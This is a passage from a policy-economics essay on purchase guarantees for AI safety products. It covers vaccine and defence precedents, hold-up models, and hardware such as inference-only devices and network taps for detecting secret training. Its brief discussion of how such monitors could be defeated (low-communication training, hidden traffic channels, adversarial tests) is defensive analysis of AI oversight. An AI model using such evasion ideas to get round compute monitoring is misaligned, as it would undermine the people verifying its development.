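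Regulators authorised four of the six vaccines. The agreements for the other two were worth up to $3.3 billion in total and served as insurance in case the others failed.

An AI safety funder should therefore estimate the cost of delay before deciding how many developers to pay. If governments need a chip monitor by the time a treaty takes effect, several parallel projects may be worth the money. If nobody can estimate the cost of delay, a second project that uses a different approach is still fairly easy to justify, but a sixth is not.

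### AI chips in Britain

The AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced an advance market commitment for AI chips in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), a letter to a parliamentary committee. The government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. He hoped that having the state as a "first customer" would help British start-ups win other customers.

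The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June. The money is for inference chips, which run trained AI models, and a further £250 million purchase of specialised hardware is to follow. Raconteur points out that the plan does not require the chips to come from companies based in Britain.

The UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* specifies only hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art", which is vague because a chip could be faster than its rivals but use more energy or cost more. The state of the art will also have moved by the time the chips arrive. The vaccine makers, by contrast, knew before they signed which strains their products had to cover.

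The plan promised an award "this summer", but on 29 July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still called the purchase "upcoming" in *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice in which it sought a site for the new supercomputer. The department expected the first hardware to be running by early 2028. That leaves too little time to design a new chip from scratch, so the commitment mainly suits companies with a design well under way.

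No award was publicly known by early December 2026, although the government may have signed a contract without announcing it. The state's Sovereign AI fund had supported chip companies by buying shares in OLIX in August (UK Government, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*) and in Fractile in November. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports the first two awards under a separate programme that pays companies to develop technology for public services. These were worth £3.1 million and £2 million, and neither was for chips.

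Even a prompt award might have changed little, because private money is plentiful in this industry. Fractile's November funding round raised more than £500 million and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A chip that outperforms the best on the market would sell without a government order. The order may be more useful as a chance to demonstrate a chip on real work. But the state now owns part of two companies that could compete for the order, so someone independent should score the entries.

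A maker of safety hardware would be in a weaker position than Fractile because it might have no other customer and no investors willing to wait. It could not start work based on an offer of "up to £150 million" for something better than today's best.

### The schemes compared

The pneumococcal scheme comes first in this table, since the others changed its design.

| Scheme | Type of payment | Stage of the technology | Means of verification | Outcome |
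|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Subsidy per dose, under a price ceiling | Late development | WHO quality check, independent committee, copayment | 161 million doses bought in 2019 |
| Frontier | Small purchases in advance, then a separately agreed price per tonne on delivery | From laboratory results to first large plants | Measurement plans and independent registries | 5% of contracted tonnes delivered by October 2026 |
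| English antibiotic subscription | Fixed yearly fee, whatever the use | Already approved | Health modelling at first, later a points system | Two drugs in the trial scheme, effect on research unknown |
| US COVID-19 vaccines, Pfizer | Price per dose on delivery | Early trials | Clinical trials and regulatory authorisation | Authorised in December 2020 |
| US COVID-19 vaccines, other developers | Development money plus orders | Laboratory work to early trials | Clinical trials and regulatory authorisation | Three of five authorised in the US |
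| British AI chips | Purchase of up to £150 million | Designs under way at young companies | Performance benchmark, not yet specified in detail | No award announced by early December 2026 |

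## When one buyer faces few suppliers

A company that makes safety hardware may have only one possible customer, and that customer can force the price down once the company has built its factory. A dominant buyer therefore has a stronger reason than most buyers to commit to terms in advance. The number of suppliers affects which kind of commitment works.

### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose a product is worth $100 million to its only buyer, costs $10 million to make and needs $60 million of research. Developing it would create $30 million of net value. But once the supplier has spent the $60 million, it can't recover that money, and the two sides bargain over the $90 million difference between the product's value and its production cost. If they split this equally, the supplier gets $45 million, which is $15 million less than it spent on research, so a supplier that expects this outcome won't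 start the research.

A binding promise worth at least $15 million more to the supplier would solve the problem. For example, the buyer could sign a contract to pay $70 million for the finished product. The supplier would cover its costs, and the buyer would keep the whole $30 million.

Promising a bonus on top of a price that the two sides will negotiate later is not enough. If the buyer offers a $30 million bonus from its own budget, it can ask for a price $30 million lower when they negotiate. The gain from a deal is still $90 million, and the supplier still gets half of it.

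The result changes if the buyer puts the $30 million in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it only if a sale takes place. The buyer can then no longer save the money by refusing to trade. A deal now brings the two sides $120 million, and the supplier's half is $60 million, just enough to pay for the research. The fund has to be twice the $15 million shortfall because the buyer gets half of it back through a lower price.

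A second supplier can make matters worse. If two companies have each spent $60 million on research and the buyer needs only one product, either would sell for slightly more than $10 million rather than sell nothing. Competition drives the price down to about $10 million, and both companies lose nearly all they spent. A company that expects a successful rival therefore needs a promise even more than one that expects to be alone.

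### The Kremer, Levin and Snyder model

The designers of the pneumococcal scheme also built the first formal model of such commitments. Kremer and colleagues set it out in full in a December 2020 working paper and published it in *Management Science* in 2022. The model has three players: a supplier that wants to maximise profit, a poor country that needs a vaccine, and a donor that buys the vaccine for the country.

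The donor first chooses the size of a fund, *F*, and a subsidy per dose, *s*, and puts the fund in escrow. The supplier sees these terms, does any remaining research and decides how large a factory to build. The two sides then bargain over all future prices and quantities at once. The supplier gets a share β of the gain from trading, and the donor gets 1 − β. If they agree, the fund pays *s* for each dose until the money runs out; otherwise they don't trade.

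Kremer and colleagues start with a product whose research is finished, so the supplier only has to choose its capacity *Q*. Let *P*(*Q*) be the value to the donor of the last unit, *c* the cost of making a unit, and κ the yearly cost of the capacity to make it. The best capacity for the two sides together satisfies

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + κ

But the supplier pays the whole of κ and gets only a share β of the gain from each extra unit. It stops building when β(*P*(*Q*) − *c*) = κ, or

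*P*(*Q*) = *c* + κ/β

The donor in the model counts only part of the country's health benefit, so even the capacity that is best for the donor and supplier together is smaller than the country would choose.

The model applies to any product. Suppose the last device in a yearly supply of *Q* thousand is worth 100 − *Q* dollars to a buyer. A device costs $10 to make, and the capacity to make one costs $30 a year. The best capacity is 60,000 devices a year, because the last one is then worth its full cost of $40. If the two sides split the gain equally, the supplier builds capacity for only 30,000.

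The loss depends heavily on who has the bargaining power. A supplier that gets 90% of the gain builds capacity for almost 57,000 devices, while one that gets a third or less builds nothing.

### Commitments that enlarge the factory

A fund doesn't improve the supplier's incentives if the buyer can redirect the money, for the same reason the $30 million bonus failed. Kremer and colleagues suggest letting the supplier sue if anyone tries to use the escrow for another purpose. Separating the donor from the agency that negotiates can have a similar effect, since the agency cannot spend the money on anything else. The vaccine scheme had roughly this structure.

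Even a secure fund may not lead the supplier to build a larger factory. Suppose the fund earns 5% interest and the supplier could collect $1 million from it today. If the supplier waits a year, it collects $1.05 million, the same amount it would have if it took the $1 million now and invested it at the same rate. A larger factory would only empty the fund faster, which gains the supplier nothing, so a sole supplier chooses the same capacity as it would without the fund. Its profit rises by β*F*, and the buyer gets nothing in return.

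The incentive improves if the interest goes back to the buyer, because delay then costs the supplier money. At 5% interest, $1 million that arrives in ten years is worth $614,000 today. However, Kremer and colleagues point out in a 2019 draft that the buyer would need an extremely large fund to get the full benefit of this design.

A supply commitment works better because it makes the supplier's share of the fund proportional to its capacity. If *q* is the target capacity that would earn the whole fund and *r* is the interest rate, the supplier now builds until

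*P*(*Q*) = *c* + κ/β − *rF*/*q*

In the example, the supply commitment that is best for the buyer raises capacity from 30,000 to 40,000. A permanent subsidy would have the same effect, but few donors can promise one.

The buyer stops at 40,000 because a supply commitment pays the same rate for every unit of capacity. To get one more unit, the buyer has to raise the rate on all of them, including those the supplier would have built anyway. Kremer and colleagues show that the gap between the value of the last unit and its cost follows the usual formula for a buyer with market power:

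(*P* − (*c* + κ)) / *P* = β / |η|

where η is the percentage change in the quantity the buyer wants when the price rises by 1%. At 40,000 devices the last one is worth $60 and costs $40, so the gap is a third of its value.

The buyer can avoid this problem with a forcing contract, which pays only if the supplier provides the full 60,000 devices. Without a subsidy, a supplier providing that many would only break even, giving up the $225,000 a year it can earn with the smaller factory. Since the supplier keeps half of any fund, a fund worth $450,000 a year is enough to persuade it. At 5% interest, that requires $9 million in escrow.

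| Commitment | Capacity (devices a year) | Cost of the fund per year | Buyer's net gain per year | Supplier's profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | $0 | $1.125 million | $225,000 |
| Plain fund that keeps its interest | 30,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Supply commitment | 40,000 | $400,000 | $1.2 million | $400,000 |
| Fixed-capacity contract | 60,000 | $450,000 | $1.575 million | $225,000 |

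The fixed-capacity contract costs slightly more than the supply commitment and adds three times as much capacity. But the buyer has to know how much capacity is best, which depends on the supplier's costs. The buyer should also pay for devices instead of the factory, because a supplier paid to build a factory could then sell it for another use, or build a poor one and abandon it. Kremer and colleagues consider the US government's order for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine to be close to a forcing contract.

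The example also shows why a dominant buyer gains most from binding itself. A fixed-capacity contract is worth $1.8 million a year to a buyer that would otherwise take two-thirds of the gain, because without the contract it would get no devices. The contract is worth $450,000 to a buyer that takes half, and less than $6,000 to one that takes a tenth. The best supply commitment is not worthwhile if the supplier's share exceeds about 58%.

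A badly designed promise can leave a weak supplier worse off than it would be without one. Kremer and colleagues studied a rule that lets the supplier sell at the subsidy rate even if the buyer doesn't agree to a price. In the $100 million example, such a rule might let the supplier exchange the product for the $30 million in escrow. If talks failed, the supplier would do this because $30 million is more than the $10 million production cost. The buyer would then get the product without paying more, so it would have no reason to offer more. The supplier would get $20 million towards its $60 million of research, compared with $45 million without the fund. A guaranteed price protects the supplier only if it covers research as well as production, which here means at least $70 million.

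### Two or more suppliers

With several suppliers, Kremer and colleagues assume that each side gets its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the buyer and suppliers could come together. Suppose two suppliers and a buyer share one $90 million gain. A supplier adds $90 million only if it arrives after the buyer and before its rival, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each supplier gets $15 million and the buyer gets $60 million. The suppliers do better than they would in a price war, but each is still $45 million short of its research costs.

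Rivals do less harm when the research is finished and the buyer can use every unit. Extra capacity lowers the value of the devices already on offer, but a supplier with rivals bears only part of that loss, so it is more willing to build. In the device example, a single supplier builds capacity for 30,000, and two suppliers together build capacity for 36,000. The total approaches 45,000 as the number of suppliers grows, still well below the best level of 60,000, so competition reduces hold-up in this model but does not remove it. Kremer and colleagues also construct an unusual demand curve for which three suppliers build less capacity than two do.

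The versions of the paper differ on how competition affects a plain fund. In the 2019 draft, Kremer and colleagues argued that two suppliers would compete for a larger share of the fund. A fund worth $480,000 a year would raise their capacity from 36,000 devices to about 41,000. They concluded that a plain fund would beat a supply commitment with three or more suppliers.

In the December 2020 version, the plain fund has no effect on capacity for any number of suppliers, as long as it keeps its interest and eventually runs out. The two versions differ in how they measure a supplier's contribution. The earlier draft credited each supplier with the part of the fund that it would collect. But if one supplier left, the other could still collect the whole fund, only more slowly, so the departing supplier added nothing to the total. The later calculation fits the definition of the Shapley value.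 The introduction to the later version still suggests that a plain fund works under intense competition, which the proof in that version contradicts.

The supply commitment keeps its advantage in the later version. With two suppliers, the best such commitment raises capacity from 36,000 to 48,000, at a cost of $480,000 a year. This supports the vaccine scheme's choice of a supply commitment, since the donors expected two suppliers at first.

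The result depends on the suppliers and the buyer negotiating as a group. If a fund paid a fixed price to whoever delivered first, and nobody could renegotiate that price, each supplier would have a reason to build quickly and deliver before its rivals. A buyer that can commit to such a rule may therefore get more from a plain fund than the model predicts.

A buyer must also decide whether it wants several suppliers. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer and colleagues contrast the vaccine scheme, which had several suppliers, with the original proposal for a single winner. Under that proposal, a price ceiling would keep the winner's price low, penalties would discourage interruptions in supply, and later commitments could pay for improved versions. But the contract would have to control one company's price and supply for many years, which may be harder than relying on competition from a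 rival.

### Products that still need research

The buyer wants to influence how much the supplier builds and, if the product is technologically distant rather than close, must also persuade the supplier to start. A plain fund can persuade the supplier to start, even though it does not enlarge the factory, because that decision depends on total profit.

Suppose the research for the device costs the equivalent of $300,000 a year. The supplier would earn only $225,000 a year from selling 30,000 devices, so it does not develop the device. A fund worth $150,000 a year adds $75,000 to its profit, just enough to cover the research. The buyer gains $1.05 million a year from a product that would not otherwise exist. A fixed-capacity contract would raise the buyer's gain to $1.5 million, but the fund would have to be worth $600,000 a year.

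That calculation assumes the research produces something useful. The buyer may be unable to describe a useful product years in advance, so a supplier could skip the research and deliver something worthless that meets the written specification. Kremer and colleagues explain why the buyer might still trade, even though refusing would seem to prevent this.

In the $100 million example, the supplier and buyer have $30 million in escrow that neither can touch without a sale. If the supplier offers a worthless product that costs nothing to make, the two can call it a sale and take $15 million each. If it did the research, the supplier would only break even, so it prefers to cheat. A larger fund doesn't help, because it increases the reward for honest work and the reward for cheating by the same amount.

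The solution is to require the consent of someone who gains nothing from releasing the fund. The vaccine scheme did this by requiring copayments from countries. Any copayment above zero is enough in the model. In practice, a supplier could secretly refund a very small one, so the buyer would want either a larger copayment or an independent committee to test the product in addition to the small copayment.

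### Withheld capacity, inflated costs and collusion

A supplier can also raise its price by building a small factory to keep its product scarce. In the device example, the two sides would agree on an average price of $47.50 for 30,000 devices but only $40 for 60,000, because the extra devices are worth less to the buyer. A price ceiling of $40 removes the incentive to do this. To accept the ceiling, the supplier would need a payment worth $225,000 a year, the profit it could earn without any agreement.

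Kremer and colleagues point out that a price ceiling alone invites renegotiation. The supplier can refuse to deliver until the buyer agrees to drop the ceiling, and a buyer with no other source may give in. The contract must therefore require the supplier to deliver a stated quantity at the ceiling price. This protects the buyer only if the supplier has enough assets to pay damages or someone else can take over the factory.

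A supplier can also exaggerate its costs. The experts who designed the vaccine scheme interviewed companies and consultants at considerable expense and still could not narrow the range of plausible production costs. Suppose the device costs either $10 or $20 to make, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer can offer two fixed-capacity contracts and let the supplier choose. If the buyer knew the cost, it would ask for 60,000 devices at $10 and 50,000 at $20.

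But a supplier with low costs could take the contract meant for high costs and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer must leave it a profit of $350,000 a year, which is $125,000 more than it would earn without any contract. The buyer can reduce this premium by making the high-cost contract smaller. Kremer and colleagues find that the best size satisfies

*P*(*Q*) = *c*ₕ + κ + (βν / (1 − ν)) · (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)

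where *c*ₕ and *c*ₗ are the high and low costs and ν is the chance that the cost is low. In the example, the buyer reduces the high-cost contract from 50,000 devices to 45,000. This lowers the premium to $100,000 and wastes $12,500 a year if the cost really is high. The 2019 draft left β out of the last term, which would have cut the contract too far, to 40,000.

A buyer that follows this advice will sometimes pay a low-cost producer far more than it spends, and critics who later learn the true costs may call the payment a giveaway. Kremer and colleagues consider this a political risk of any well-designed scheme, and the vaccine scheme did attract such criticism.

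A high price does not prove that a supplier is exaggerating. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer and colleagues note that a vaccine company may refuse a price well above its production cost because the subsidy may not cover all of its spending on capacity, or because it may fear that richer countries will demand the same price.

If neither side knows the production cost when they sign, the supplier has no cost information to hide. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a buyer may therefore prefer a distant product to a close one, even though it has to help pay for the research. In the device example, the buyer would prefer the distant product if the research cost less than about $219,000 a year. But they assume that the research always succeeds. They also acknowledge in *Advance Market Commitments* that researchers may know more than the funder about whether a distant product will work,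 which gives the supplier other information to hide.

Suppliers with nearly finished products also have an incentive to lobby for specifications that fit their own technology and exclude their rivals'. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products, with a competition to decide which commitments get funding. A company would then find it harder to secure the money by influencing a single committee.

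Even ordinary negotiation can favour the supplier when the buyer is in a hurry. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* warns that companies would not begin work until they had agreed prices and contract terms, which could take a long time, and that vaccine manufacturers have a significant advantage.

Two suppliers may collude instead of competing. Suppose they bid for an order every year, and each can either share the order at a high price or undercut the other and take all of it. Undercutting brings one year's full profit and then starts a price war. At 10% interest, sharing the orders forever is worth 5.5 times a year's full profit to each supplier, so neither has much reason to undercut. If the buyer instead places one order every ten years, sharing is worth about 81% of the profit on an order, which is less than the 100% a supplier gets by undercutting. Large,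 infrequent contracts therefore make collusion harder, but the loser may close its factory, which would leave the buyer with a single supplier at the next auction.

### Evidence from defence procurement

Governments have long faced these problems when buying weapons. The national military is usually the only domestic buyer of a country's fighter aircraft, and the manufacturer needs the government's permission to export them. Several companies may compete to design an aircraft, but the winner often remains the only producer for decades.

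The economist William Rogerson argued in 1989 that profits on production serve as prizes for innovation. A government struggles to write a contract that rewards a good design, because quality is hard to describe in terms that a court could check. The government can instead let the company with the winning design earn more from production than the company needs to stay in business. Companies then invest in research to win those profits.

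Rogerson tested this idea with the share prices of companies that competed for 12 major American aerospace systems. Winning a contract raised a company's value relative to the losers', which suggests that investors expected production to be profitable. This is good evidence that the prizes existed, though it doesn't show that they were the right size. Investors may also have expected the winner to gain exports, or experience that would help it win later contracts.

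This arrangement depends on the government's reputation more than on money in escrow. A military that keeps buying new weapons has a reason to let today's winner earn a profit, since companies would otherwise spend less on the next competition. A funder that plans to buy only one kind of safety device has no such reputation to protect, so suppliers have less reason to trust it without a binding contract. Paying for research through production profits also gives the producer little reason to cut costs if the government bases its price on the costs the producer reports.

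To keep a producer's price down, a government can pay for a second source, meaning another company that makes the same product or a close substitute. In 1984 the US Air Force divided an order for 160 fighter engines between General Electric, which received 120, and Pratt & Whitney, which had been the only supplier. Pratt & Whitney had offered better terms once it faced a rival.

The savings from a second source are harder to measure. Nobody can observe what the original supplier would have charged without competition, and its costs would normally have fallen anyway as its workers gained experience. Comparing prices before and after the second source enters therefore overstates the savings. The second source also has to build its own production line. If this costs $200 million and the remaining orders are worth $1 billion, competition must lower prices by 20% to recover that cost. The Pentagon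 faced a similar choice over a second engine for the F-35 fighter and cancelled the engine in 2011, before development was complete.

A second source can also take away the profit that rewards the original research. If companies expect the government to give their designs to a rival, they will invest less in the next design. The buyer can reduce this problem by announcing its plans for a second source before the design competition begins and paying the designer separately.

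The model by Che, Iossa and Rey helps a buyer decide how to divide an inventor's reward between a cash prize and the production contract. Because the buyer does not know what production will cost, whoever gets the contract will keep some profit, and the buyer can use that profit to reward the invention by favouring the inventor. A slight preference costs little, because it changes the winner only when the rival's costs are close to the inventor's. As the preference grows, the work can go to a much more expensive producer, so beyond some point it is cheaper to pay the rest of the reward in cash.

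## Designing a purchase guarantee for an AI safety product

A few companies could be the main users of an AI safety product, control the models its suppliers need to develop it, and be able to build it themselves. This would make it harder to tell the buyer from the possible makers than it is with a fighter aircraft.

### AI companies as users, gatekeepers and rivals

According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose*, a study of Europe's planned AI data centres, only leading AI companies such as OpenAI, xAI and Google generate very high computing workloads. A device for the largest data centres would therefore have very few users, so its supplier would face a risk of hold-up.

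Suppliers also need access that only AI companies can give. A team with a new interpretability tool has to try it on advanced models whose weights are secret, and an auditor needs to see records and question staff. A funder may also depend on the companies for information when writing a specification. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about how AI research is changing stays inside the companies. A company can use its control over access to charge suppliers, delay a tool it dislikes, or admit only suppliers it expects to be friendly.

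An AI company that can build the product itself has a further advantage in bargaining. If its engineers could make a monitor for $5 million, it has little reason to pay an outsider more. Outsiders may not enter the market if they expect to compete with engineers who have inside knowledge of the model. The company's own tool may work well, but rival companies and foreign governments would have little reason to believe its results.

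Chip makers have similar power over some hardware. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a technical note last updated in April 2026, explains that modifying the proprietary switches that link chips inside a rack (a cabinet of servers) requires the switch maker's help.

The funder should arrange access before it opens the scheme. It could ask AI companies and chip makers to sign an agreement that gives every qualified team the same access on published terms. A company that wants to compete for the orders should have no say in the specification or the test. For audits, the fund can pay the auditors and let an independent body assign them to companies. Otherwise, an auditor that earns most of its income from one AI company would have a reason not to upset it.

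### Governments, donors and companies as buyers

Only a government can both buy the product and require people to use it. It can keep buying for decades, but its priorities change with elections. Its specifications can also be vague, as Britain's was in its chip commitment.

Donors can act faster and accept more risk of failure, but they cannot make anyone install a device or open a model to auditors. Donors whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company also have a financial stake in how far a device restricts that company, so they should hand both the money and the decisions to an independent body.

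A pool of AI companies would share the cost of a product that none would pay for alone, and its members would know what works in their own data centres. Frontier shows that rival companies can buy together. But the members would tend to choose a specification that barely restricts them, and a joint purchase by competitors could break competition law. A pool is better suited to products its members already want, such as protection against the theft of model weights.

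For a product that restricts AI companies, the most promising arrangement is probably for a donor to pay for the early devices and a government to promise to use them. The pneumococcal scheme split its costs similarly, with one fund paying the subsidy and Gavi paying most of the ordinary price.

### The products people have proposed

Delaney's proposal to buy devices that restrict a data centre to inference (running existing models) comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises the plan as letting people keep using existing AI systems while governments monitor data centres for secret training. Without such monitoring, a government might have to switch off the chips altogether to be sure of stopping training.

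Training requires servers to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends and receives mostly text. A simple device that limits how fast data enters and leaves a rack can therefore hinder training while still letting a model answer questions.

A network tap is more thorough because it copies the traffic on a cable. The technical note on taps describes a system in which the operator first declares which models it is running. The taps record a digital fingerprint of each message, while the operator keeps the contents. Inspectors later check whether the recorded traffic is consistent with the declaration. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes a design that uses random samples to reduce the work of checking. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance (1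 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

Many of the parts already exist. Automated trading networks, including one at the German stock exchange, use taps built from programmable chips. A complete system does not exist yet, and experts disagree about whether one could be ready soon. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because some kinds of training need much less communication than the restrictions assume. With today's algorithms, its author would expect substantial delays from any one of three stricter measures:

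- accounting for more than 95% of the computing
- re-running outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic as a hidden channel
- wiping each server's memory every few minutes

The author later became more optimistic that engineers could develop some of these measures at short notice. Memory wipes look the least ready. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from tests on smaller systems, that wiping a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and 24 hours with them. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), David (in Somerville) still considered the tools for checking data centres unready for use. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the published prototypes support his view.

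Other verification hardware could allow some training under agreed rules. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a secure processor to an AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it could confirm how much computing power and data a training run used, but it could reveal nothing about data centres without it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides could check.

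Fist and colleagues, who work with the American think tank Institute for Progress, want the US government to speed up development of this technology so that countries that distrust each other can reach agreements. They are unsure whether governments should slow AI down, so they favour policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.

Another proposal covers interpretability tools, audits and secure computing clusters. Donors would add to the price AI companies pay for the first purchases of a tool that meets a specification. The proposal uses a guarantee because these products fall between research and business, so existing funders struggle to support them.

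Audits are the easiest AI safety product to buy now. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that audits give investors, customers and regulators information they would otherwise lack. A guarantee would pay for more audits and for auditors to be independent, and nothing new would have to be invented first. Interpretability tools still lack an accepted test, but a fund could buy a narrower service, such as checking 100 models a year for hidden triggers.

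Secure computing products are already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can prove to outsiders that it is genuine and has the latest security updates, and that a related technology can show which code is running in a protected part of the chip. But researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, especially when they had physical access to the machine.

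Lucid Computing, a company of 15 people, raised $13 million from investors in November 2026 to sell proof of where an AI model runs. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) explains that a contract can require work to stay in the European Union, but it cannot show which chips did the work. It is still uncertain whether customers will pay for proof before regulators demand it.

| Product | Present state | Likely customer | Case for a purchase guarantee |
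|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only devices | Parts exist, no complete system | Governments, under a law or treaty | Good once a prototype passes its tests |
| Secure processors in sealed enclosures | Needs much more development | Governments, under a law or treaty | Too early |
| Audits | On sale | AI companies, insurers, regulators | Good for a fixed number each year |
| Interpretability tools | Research tools, no accepted test | AI companies | Weak, except for narrow services |
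| Secure computing | On sale, with known weaknesses | Businesses with sensitive data | Weak, since private money is available |

### An order for 10,000 devices

The following example uses invented figures for an inference-only device. A funder guarantees to buy 10,000 devices at $14,000 each, or $140 million in total, and plans to install one per rack. Each device costs $4,000 to make, which leaves a margin of $100 million to pay for research. A team spends $20 million on research and has a 40% chance of success.

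By the entry formula for prizes, each of four teams can expect

$100 million × (1 − 0.6⁴) / 4 ≈ $21.8 million

A fifth team would reduce each team's expected share to $18.4 million, less than the research costs, so four teams enter. The probability that at least one succeeds is 87%. Each team's expected share is the same if successful teams divide the order equally.

A price of $14,000 is at least plausible. If a rack of advanced chips costs $3 million, that is about 0.5% of the rack's cost. The technical note on taps estimates that tapping the traffic inside a data centre would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost, and sets a target of less than 5% of the cost of the monitored computing, ideally below 1%.

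The number of capable teams is harder to guess. If only two firms are able to enter, each expects $32 million and the chance of success falls to 64%. The funder is then paying more than it needs to, since the same two firms would have entered for a much lower price:

| Teams | Lowest price per device that attracts them | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | 40% |
| 2 | $10,250 | 64% |
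| 3 | $11,650 | 78% |
| 4 | $13,190 | 87% |
| 5 | $14,840 | 92% |

Before setting the price, the funder should find out how many teams have the necessary engineers and access. If there are only two, the funder could save $37.5 million on a successful order by offering $10,250, or pay to help a third team start.

A gatekeeper can do even more damage. Suppose the teams need a switch maker's cooperation and the switch maker can bargain for half of the winner's margin. That leaves only $50 million for the suppliers, so a lone team would just break even and a second would lose money. The chance of success falls from 87% to 40% at best. The funder would have to raise the price to about $22,400 to bring back all four teams, so it is worth negotiating an access agreement first.

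### The terms of the contract

The specification should describe what the device must achieve and let suppliers choose the method. For example, it could require a device to make any training run at least 1,000 times slower while slowing ordinary inference by no more than 2%. The device would also have to keep weights and customers' messages secret, and fit racks from at least two chip makers without changes to the chips.

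Inference is easy to measure, but testing the requirement that covers "any training run" takes an adversarial test, in which experts try to defeat the device. The funder could give two independent teams the full design, 20 devices and six months to try to train a model in secret. It could also offer $1 million to anyone else who succeeds. Honest suppliers need this scrutiny too, because they can make mistakes. Amodo Design, for example, had to correct its first published wiping times because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

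A test on twenty racks can't cover every attack that might work across thousands, so the $1 million reward should stay open while deliveries continue. If somebody defeats the device, the funder would stop accepting deliveries until the supplier had fixed the flaw at its own expense, including in devices already installed. The organisers would keep the method of attack secret until then.

A supply commitment would make each supplier's share of the order depend on its capacity. If the target is 5,000 devices a year, a supplier that promises 2,500 a year can sell half of the 10,000 guaranteed devices.

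The tail price could be $5,000 each for up to 20,000 further devices over the next five years. This would cover the production cost and prevent the supplier from charging $50,000 each if a new treaty makes the devices urgent. The guarantee has to state who will buy at this price, or that nobody has promised to.

The funder could require a device to pass the test by the end of 2029 and could accept deliveries until the end of 2031. The $140 million would stay in escrow until then. The funder would receive the interest and any money left at the end.

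### When operators do not want the device

The main weakness of this scheme is that data centre operators may not want the device even if it works and is free. In the vaccine scheme, a country's copayment was some evidence that the product was useful. But countries benefited from the vaccine, whereas an operator bears the cost of a device that mainly protects other people.

Suppose the device reduces the value of a $3 million rack by 5%, or $150,000, because the owner can no longer switch the rack to training, and that this restriction is worth $500,000 to everyone else. Installing the device would then bring society a net benefit of $336,000, after subtracting the owner's loss and the device's full price of $14,000. But the owner would refuse the device even for free, so it would fail a copayment test. To persuade the owners of all 10,000 racks, the funder would have to pay them $1.5 billion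 in compensation, more than ten times the cost of the devices.

Interruptions can also cost more than the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. If a year of downtime costs about the same, a daily 43-minute memory wipe, which takes up 3% of running time, would cost $15 million a year. Such a site might have 700 racks, and buying a device for each would be a one-time cost of less than $10 million.

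The funder should pay for devices that pass the test and accept the risk that operators never install them. Suppliers cannot control installation. If payment depended on it and they saw only a 50% chance that it would happen, their expected margin would fall to $50 million, and again at most one team would enter.

A purchase guarantee still needs some evidence that the devices are useful. The copayment should come from whoever wants the proof, such as a government that hopes to inspect data centres. If the government pays $2,000 per device from its own budget, it probably expects to use the devices. This is weaker evidence than a copayment from a user, because the government may be wrong about whether operators or other countries will accept them.

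The specification can also include a feature that operators want, such as a limit on outgoing data, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of a single rack would take almost four months, although a thief with access to many racks could do it much faster. If operators pay for that protection, their copayment shows that the security function is useful, but not that the device would stop secret training.

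### Creating demand

A law could require operators to install the devices. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level increases investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market. An earlier model from Laufer and colleagues predicted that weak rules could make companies invest less, but Tsoy does not find this effect. His model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it gives limited guidance on rules for secret training.

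The practical obstacle in the United States is political. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a president cannot simply reorganise the country's computing, because the laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide constitutional claims. Legislators may also hesitate to require a device that nobody sells. A purchase guarantee could remove that reason for hesitating by getting the device made before they vote.

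Under an international agreement, operators who had refused a free device would compete to buy one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires chips to stay switched off unless inspectors can verify that nobody is using them for prohibited training. According to its notes, this gives countries a reason to accept supervision, since they can keep using chips that inspectors can check. On Carnegie's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre that is switched off loses nearly $10 million a week, so devices for the whole site would pay for themselves in about a week.

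Demand could appear so suddenly that an ordinary company can hardly plan for it. A supplier might wait ten years for a treaty that never comes, or one might come before the device is ready. The guarantee is therefore best understood as insurance. Its value depends on how likely an agreement is and how much better the devices would be than inspectors who make sure the chips stay off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification in the near future.

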